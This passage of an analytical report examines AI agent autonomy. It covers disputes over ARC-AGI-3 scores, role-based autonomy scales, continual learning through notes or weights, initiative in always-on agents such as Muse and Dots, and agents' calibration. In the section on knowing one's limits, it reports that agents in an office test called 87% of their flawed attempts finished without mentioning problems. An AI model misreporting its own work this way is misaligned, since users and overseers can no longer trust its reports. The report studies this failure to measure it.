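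People see a coloured picture, while the models in OpenAI's tests received each frame as text, with a symbol for each of the 4,096 cells. Low scores might therefore have reflected trouble recognising shapes in text more than trouble exploring.

*DiG-bench* (2026) offers some support for this. It presents five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than models. Some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature, so the imitation was only approximate, and the text games may have been easier for models.

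The ARC Prize Foundation replies that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game when researchers at Duke University gave it a better scaffold but the same frames. Perception therefore cannot have been the obstacle in that game. Later scores near 100% on the whole test show that the format did not make the games impossible to solve, though it may have made them harder for the models of early 2026.

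### Cost and the limit on actions

Testing a model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent when it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible, because such a slow solution would earn at most 4% for that level. But levels come in order, so an agent stopped on the second level never reaches the later ones, which count for more and which it might have played well. The cutoff would mainly affect agents that learn slowly at first.

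The action count also leaves out the cost of the model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each success. The model was therefore far less cost-efficient than people, although it needed fewer moves. The leaderboard's notes set a $10,000 cost limit for displayed systems, and every Astra run that ARC Prize reported cost more.

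### How much of the scaffold should count

The harness can affect the score more than how much the model reasons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the provider adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW adds that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two models had used different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, the increase was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

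OpenAI had examined the reason in July. The official program discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. The program also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, enough for at most about 42 frames. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

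ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare companies. The harness gives the model all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should need nothing more. But the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The provider adapter is closer to their situation and to how people use these models in practice, so its score seems more relevant for judging what an agent can do. This argument doesn't extend to tools for running code, because the testers had nothing comparable.

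Scores from scaffolds built for the games are harder to interpret. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a scaffold can control the agent's memory, tools and planning, and whether it takes one action at a time or several. The test specifies none of these. Part of the score may therefore reflect the designer's understanding of the games. The Duke scaffold raised Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, which the designers had not seen.

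In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% on the public games with a scaffold around Claude Opus 5, compared with 30% for the model alone. The two figures used different test conditions, so the gap does not measure the scaffold's contribution. The public games are also easier than the private ones, and anyone can study them. To make this point, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The foundation lists results like NVIDIA's on a separate ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard, where most scores are self-reported.

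The annual ARC Prize competition is a better test of such systems, because entrants may build scaffolds for this kind of game but cannot see the games used for the final score. Their programs must also run offline on limited hardware. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% in December. The same group had won a 2025 preview competition, which had only three hidden games, with 12.58%. Its preview entry used a small network that learned which actions would change the picture and tried those first.

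## Which abilities would mark a further step in agency

AI agents now seem able to explore, at least in small games. Other parts of agency are still weak or poorly measured, including the ability to retain lessons from experience, start useful work without being asked, and judge one's own work. The best-known scales of autonomy rank systems by how the AI and a person divide the work, so they do not measure these abilities directly.

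### Scales based on roles

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) defines six levels of autonomy by the AI's role, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five by the user's role.

| Level | Role of the AI (2023 scale) | Role of the user (2025 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Not included |
| 1 | Tool for routine parts of a task | Operator, who plans and directs the work |
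| 2 | Consultant, active only when a person calls on it | Collaborator, who shares the work and can take over |
| 3 | Collaborator, on equal terms with a person | Consultant, who gives feedback and preferences |
| 4 | Expert, which leads while a person guides it | Approver, who signs off on important actions and removes obstacles |
| 5 | Agent, fully autonomous | Observer, who can watch the work or shut it down |

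The scales also differ on how far autonomy depends on capability. Morris and colleagues hold that more capable systems unlock higher levels, although people may choose a lower one. Their example for level 5 was an autonomous personal assistant, which did not yet exist. They thought it would probably require a system that matched the top 1% of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares the three scales, notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's depends on what the system can do, from a single automated task at level 1 to all tasks without oversight at level 5.

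One product can occupy several levels at once. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* places the OpenAI product at levels 2, 3 and 4 of the user-based scale. The user could take over the work, and the agent could ask for feedback and sometimes went ahead if none came.

### Permission to act alone and the ability to do it well

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with a single agent that is asked to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, its tools and the computer are the same at every level. At level 1 the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries, summarises reports and completes lines of code. At level 4 the agent makes its own plan and chooses its own data, but asks the user for passwords and for approval of the report's format. At level 5 it delivers a finished report with figures, and the user's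 only control is an off switch.

Suppose this agent chooses unsuitable data for one report in five. A level 1 user might notice the problem while working with the data, whereas a level 5 user receives a polished report based on it. The higher level gives the agent more permission but does not make it better at choosing data. Conversely, an agent that always chose well might stay at level 1 because its user wanted to learn the subject.

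*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the oil company ExxonMobil, uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for what it may do. Employers already make this distinction for people, who may be able to do something and still need approval. An agent's capability sets the upper limit on its freedom, and the company decides how much to grant within that limit, according to the risk and whether mistakes can be undone. For example, a coding agent's changes to a shared repository are usually reversible, but commands to a chemical plant are not.

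Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a standby user helps in later rounds, first with approvals, then with advice, then more directly, until the agent reaches that rate. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to get there.

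An agent might fall short of level 5 because it lacks skill or because its developer made it stop for approval, so this procedure measures both ability and design. The record of the user's help would often show the reason, since it would show whether the user only clicked "approve" or had to choose the data because the agent couldn't.

### Continual learning: notes, long context and changed weights

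Continual learning would make an agent more valuable the longer it stayed in a job. An agent with fixed weights and no saved records, however capable, can't build on what it learned in earlier months.

An agent can carry a lesson forward in several places:

*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *o*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *m*ₜ; θ ).

The action *a*ₜ depends on the current observation *o*ₜ, the record *h*ₜ of the current job, any notes *m*ₜ the scaffold has retrieved, and the weights θ. A longer context window allows a longer *h*ₜ. Saving notes changes what can appear in *m*ₜ, and only training changes θ.

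An agent might learn that the large meeting room needs a day's notice. If this rule is only in the context window, it guides the agent until the job ends or a summary leaves it out. If the rule is kept as a note, the agent has to save it, find it next time and apply it. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the rule takes effect in only 73% of cases. A rule learned in the weights needs no retrieval and can influence the agent in situations that nobody thought to describe in a note.

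Changing the weights has drawbacks. One example may not be enough to teach the rule, and training on it can damage unrelated abilities. After training on games, for instance, SIMA 2 scored 20% lower than the original model on science questions. Researchers call the trade-off between learning quickly and retaining earlier knowledge the stability–plasticity dilemma. Notes are also easier to inspect and delete, and they can belong to one user, whereas a company's customers normally share the same weights.

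Recent methods show that agents can improve by keeping notes. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent stored verdicts on its results and later corrections in an external memory while its weights stayed fixed. With this memory, the language model Mistral Large succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as with a fixed collection of reference documents. The agent also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. The gain also appeared with Claude Sonnet 5, so it did not depend on one model.

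Stored lessons can also do harm when applied to the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies agents that revise written skills as they repair programs. A rule learned from boundary errors, such as a loop that runs once too often, may enter the prompt for a sorting problem, where it does not apply. Leaving the model's weights unchanged avoids the interference that weight updates can cause, but it does not prevent this kind, so the agent has to learn which tasks each lesson fits.

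Of the agents described so far, SIMA 2 is the clearest example of one that improved through changes to its weights, but Google DeepMind's team organised its practice in rounds and retrained the model between them. An agent that learned during ordinary work for a user would be a considerable step further.

Researchers disagree about whether notes are enough. Karpathy complains that agents do not remember what people tell them, which suggests that something basic is missing. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent does not need constant updates to its weights. In its framework, an inner loop updates the stored knowledge after each experience, and an outer loop improves how the agent manages it. Such an agent would learn facts as well as what to write down and when to look it up. Claude lacked that second skill in the first Vending-Bench, where it wrote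 daily summaries but never reread them.

How well notes work probably depends on the lesson. They suit facts, rules and procedures, and GPT-6 Astra's notes on the controls of an unfamiliar game helped it considerably. They seem less suited to skills that people learn through practice and cannot fully describe. Claude Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch AI's graphics in its context and still produced a cluttered chart. This is one case, and a better model might learn the style from the same samples, but it shows that a model can have the relevant information in context without learning from it.

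A convincing test of learning would give an agent several weeks of related tasks, with feedback after each. A second copy would get the same tasks in the same order, but the testers would wipe its memory every evening. Both would then attempt new tasks that call for the same lessons in a different form. If the first copy's success rate rose from 40% to 60% and the second's from 40% to 48%, the later tasks were probably easier, and learning would account for about 12 of the first copy's 20 points.

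Both copies would also need the same number of attempts, because repetition alone solves some tasks. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt solves a task within five attempts 23% of the time without learning anything. Finally, the testers should repeat some unrelated tasks from before the trial to see whether the agent has got worse at them.

### Initiative: noticing work that nobody requested

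An agent shows initiative when it starts useful work that nobody has specifically requested. This would change its role because people would no longer have to notice every problem before the agent could help. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates the authority to start a task from the authority to carry it out or divide it into parts.

Initiative is also separate from the role-based levels. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, a level 1 agent may suggest work the user had not thought of, although it waits for approval, while a level 5 agent may finish a long job alone without ever going beyond the request.

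Several companies now sell agents that are meant to show initiative. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Muse runs on its own virtual machine and can keep working while the user is offline. Foroudian reports in *Meta Muse* (2026) that a separate system called Sentinel controls Muse's internet access and requires the user's approval for actions such as sending an email or buying something.

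OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots. Each Dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has a cloud computer and a browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). Between conversations, it can review the connected apps and run scheduled checks, but its background research is read-only (Southern, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, 2026). It can therefore find a suspicious bill on its own, but it cannot use its background research tools to dispute the charge. Users decide what else it may do without their involvement and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

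One example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. A timer runs the model at intervals with a standing instruction to check whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the model stops until the next interval.

A timer does not rule out initiative. A language model computes only when a program calls it, so something always has to start it, whether a clock or an incoming email. An accountant who reviews the books every Friday also follows a schedule, and shows initiative in what they find. What matters is how much of the need someone had already specified:

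- "Send me the sales figures every Monday" specifies both the time and the work. Carrying it out takes no initiative.
- "Tell me when a flat in my price range appears" specifies what to look for. The agent has to recognise a match, but the user has already identified the need.
- If the agent finds that the user forgot to send an invoice, and nobody had told it to look for missing invoices, it has noticed a need.

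In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent watches for suitable apartments to fulfill a standing request. In another, it catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill, which comes closer to initiative unless the developers had told the agent to compare bills.

OpenAI says the forgotten invoice is a real case. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes the company's account of an early tester whose Dot noticed the omission, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. Ortiz (2026) writes in *Dots opens up* that she had been sceptical of agents, but that a Dot she set up and gave no further instructions made observations that "honestly amazed" her. These reports suggest that current agents can notice useful things. They come from a company promoting its product and from one enthusiastic reviewer, so they do not establish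 how often the agents are right.

False alarms could easily outnumber good suggestions, because most messages need no action. Suppose an agent reads 200 messages a day and two of them reveal a real need. If it catches 90% of the needs and wrongly flags 2% of the other messages, it will average 1.8 useful alerts and about four useless ones a day, so fewer than a third of its alerts will be useful even though it rarely misjudges a message. A user who remembers the agent catching a forgotten invoice may overlook the useless alerts and the needs it missed.

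Agents also show signs of weak initiative. Andon Labs' shop agent, for example, did not enforce an attendance policy until someone reminded it. An agent that notices a need must also work out whose need it is. Reynar, writing for a company that sells workplace automation, gives the example of a supplier who emails one employee a new renewal date. A personal agent may tell that employee but not the colleagues who have to act on the date.

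Research requires a more demanding kind of initiative. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks AI scientists on six levels of autonomy. At level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments within a question that people have set. At level 4, it forms subsidiary questions within a broad field, and at level 5 it first identifies the important problems itself. Such choices require judgement without quick feedback, and agents are still weaker at this than experienced researchers.

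To test initiative, researchers could put an agent in a simulated office for a month and tell it only whom it assists. They would plant problems such as a double payment, a travel conflict and a contract about to renew. They would also plant decoys, such as two identical payments for two real purchases, and some problems outside the agent's role. The agent would earn points for useful discoveries made in time, lose points for interruptions and lose more for harmful actions. An experienced human assistant would do the same month's work for comparison. The planted problems should differ from the examples in product announcements, since developers may have trained their agents to look for those.

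### Knowing one's own limits

An agent that knows its limits recognises when its work is unfinished, asks when the instructions leave out something important, and can predict whether it will succeed. Morris and colleagues include knowing when to ask for help among the abilities that any test of general intelligence should cover. They also assume that even a fully autonomous agent would know when to consult people.

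An agent's ability to warn users about its own failures determines how much they gain from delegation. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 jobs correctly and flags 15 of the 20 failures, along with 8 correct jobs. The user can check those 23 jobs and accept the other 77, of which 72 (94%) are correct. In the December office test, agents reported 87% of their flawed attempts as finished without mentioning a limitation. At that rate, and with no false alarms, the agent in this example would flag only about three failures. The user would accept the other 97 jobs, of which 82% would be correct, compared with 80% if the user accepted everything.

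Agents were also poor at assessing themselves in Epoch AI's November test and in the formal planning experiment, where they rarely recognised impossible tasks. But Claude Opus 4.7's questions about the visa application show that current models can sometimes ask at the right moment.

Asking well is harder than asking often. An agent should ask when

(1 − *p*) · *L* > *c*,

where *p* is its probability of guessing correctly, *L* is the loss from a wrong guess and *c* is the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose an agent is 90% sure which supplier the user wants, a wrong order would cost $500 and an interruption costs $5. The expected loss from guessing is $50, so it should ask. If the uncertainty concerned a font that would cost $2 to change, the expected loss would be 20 cents, and it should guess.

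The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that was 99.5% sure about the supplier, but actually had only a 90% chance of being right, would estimate the expected loss at $2.50 and place the order without asking. Overconfidence can therefore look like a failure to communicate. The agent also needs a reasonable estimate of *L*, and Feng and colleagues point out that it can be hard to tell which actions are consequential. They add that users who have too little to do may begin to approve requests without reading them, which makes asking a weaker safeguard.

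Researchers call confidence calibrated if it matches the results. When a calibrated agent gives itself a 70% chance on many tasks, it succeeds at about 70% of them. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Here *p*ᵢ is the agent's forecast for task *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *N* is the number of tasks. Lower scores are better. Consider an agent that succeeds at half of its tasks:

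| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score | Use to someone delegating work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every task | No | 0.45 | Misleading |
| 50% for every task | Yes | 0.25 | Gives the average, but not which tasks to delegate |
| 90% for half the tasks and 10% for the rest, both accurate | Yes | 0.09 | Identifies which tasks to delegate |

Good forecasts should be possible because some failures are consistent. GPT-5, for example, failed some METR tasks every time. A model that could recognise such tasks in advance would save its users time, even if it solved no more of them. OSWorld 2.0 and METR's time horizon do not measure this ability, because they score the agent's work and not its prediction of how the work will go. The false reports in the office test concern how agents judge their work afterwards, which is a different skill from forecasting.

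Testers could extend the assisted evaluation to cover all of this. The agent would state its chance of success before each task and again at the end. A standby user would know some missing facts, and the agent would lose points for each question it asked. In some tasks the agent would need a fact that only the user knew, while in others it could find the missing fact in a file or safely ignore it. Agents that asked about everything or never asked would score poorly. Testers should also include impossible tasks, where the right result is an early and accurate refusal.

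### Separate thresholds or gradual progress

An agent can improve at set tasks without acquiring these abilities, which is one reason to treat them as separate thresholds. In the office test, for example, high-scoring agents did not reliably assess themselves. A better model with fixed weights may do every job better from the start, but without useful notes it will not improve with experience. The usual training methods may also leave such gaps. Reinforcement learning rewards finished tasks, and a task with an instruction and a final check offers no reward for finding other work that needed doing.

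*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) expresses the threshold view in numbers. To count as "self-improving", a system must, among other conditions, gain capability from the resources it uses for at least seven consecutive days in at least one field. Numerical thresholds make claims easier to check, but the scale allows fields to tighten them over time, which suggests that they are conventions for dividing a continuous quantity.

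*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree, with the system taking over more control as users and developers specify less. The history of Dots fits this view. *OpenAI подолав шлях від чат-бота до інструменту кодування та особистого помічника* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's enterprise product team, said users could already use Codex to do much of what Dots do, though with more effort, and that the product depended largely on presentation rather than new technology. Exploration is a stronger precedent, since general-purpose models became good at it in one kind of game within nine months, without a separate mechanism.

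Gradual improvement can also look like a threshold if people demand a long run without mistakes. Suppose a company will stop checking an agent's work after it completes 600 tasks in a month with no unreported failure. If the agent's unreported failure rate is 1% per task, it has a 0.2% chance of passing. At 0.1% the chance is 55%, and at 0.01% it is 94%. Steady improvement would therefore take the agent from almost certain to fail to very likely to pass, and the company would stop checking its work all at once.

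Self-assessment and initiative seem more likely to develop gradually. Both build on skills that models already have in part, and developers can train them directly, for example by penalising false reports of success in tasks that a program can check. Making models larger may not be enough, since the best performers still make so many false reports. Continual learning seems more like a separate step. An agent's notes can improve gradually, but learning from each user's work by changing the model's weights would require companies to train and store models differently, and to find out what each agent had learned before trusting it with the next job.
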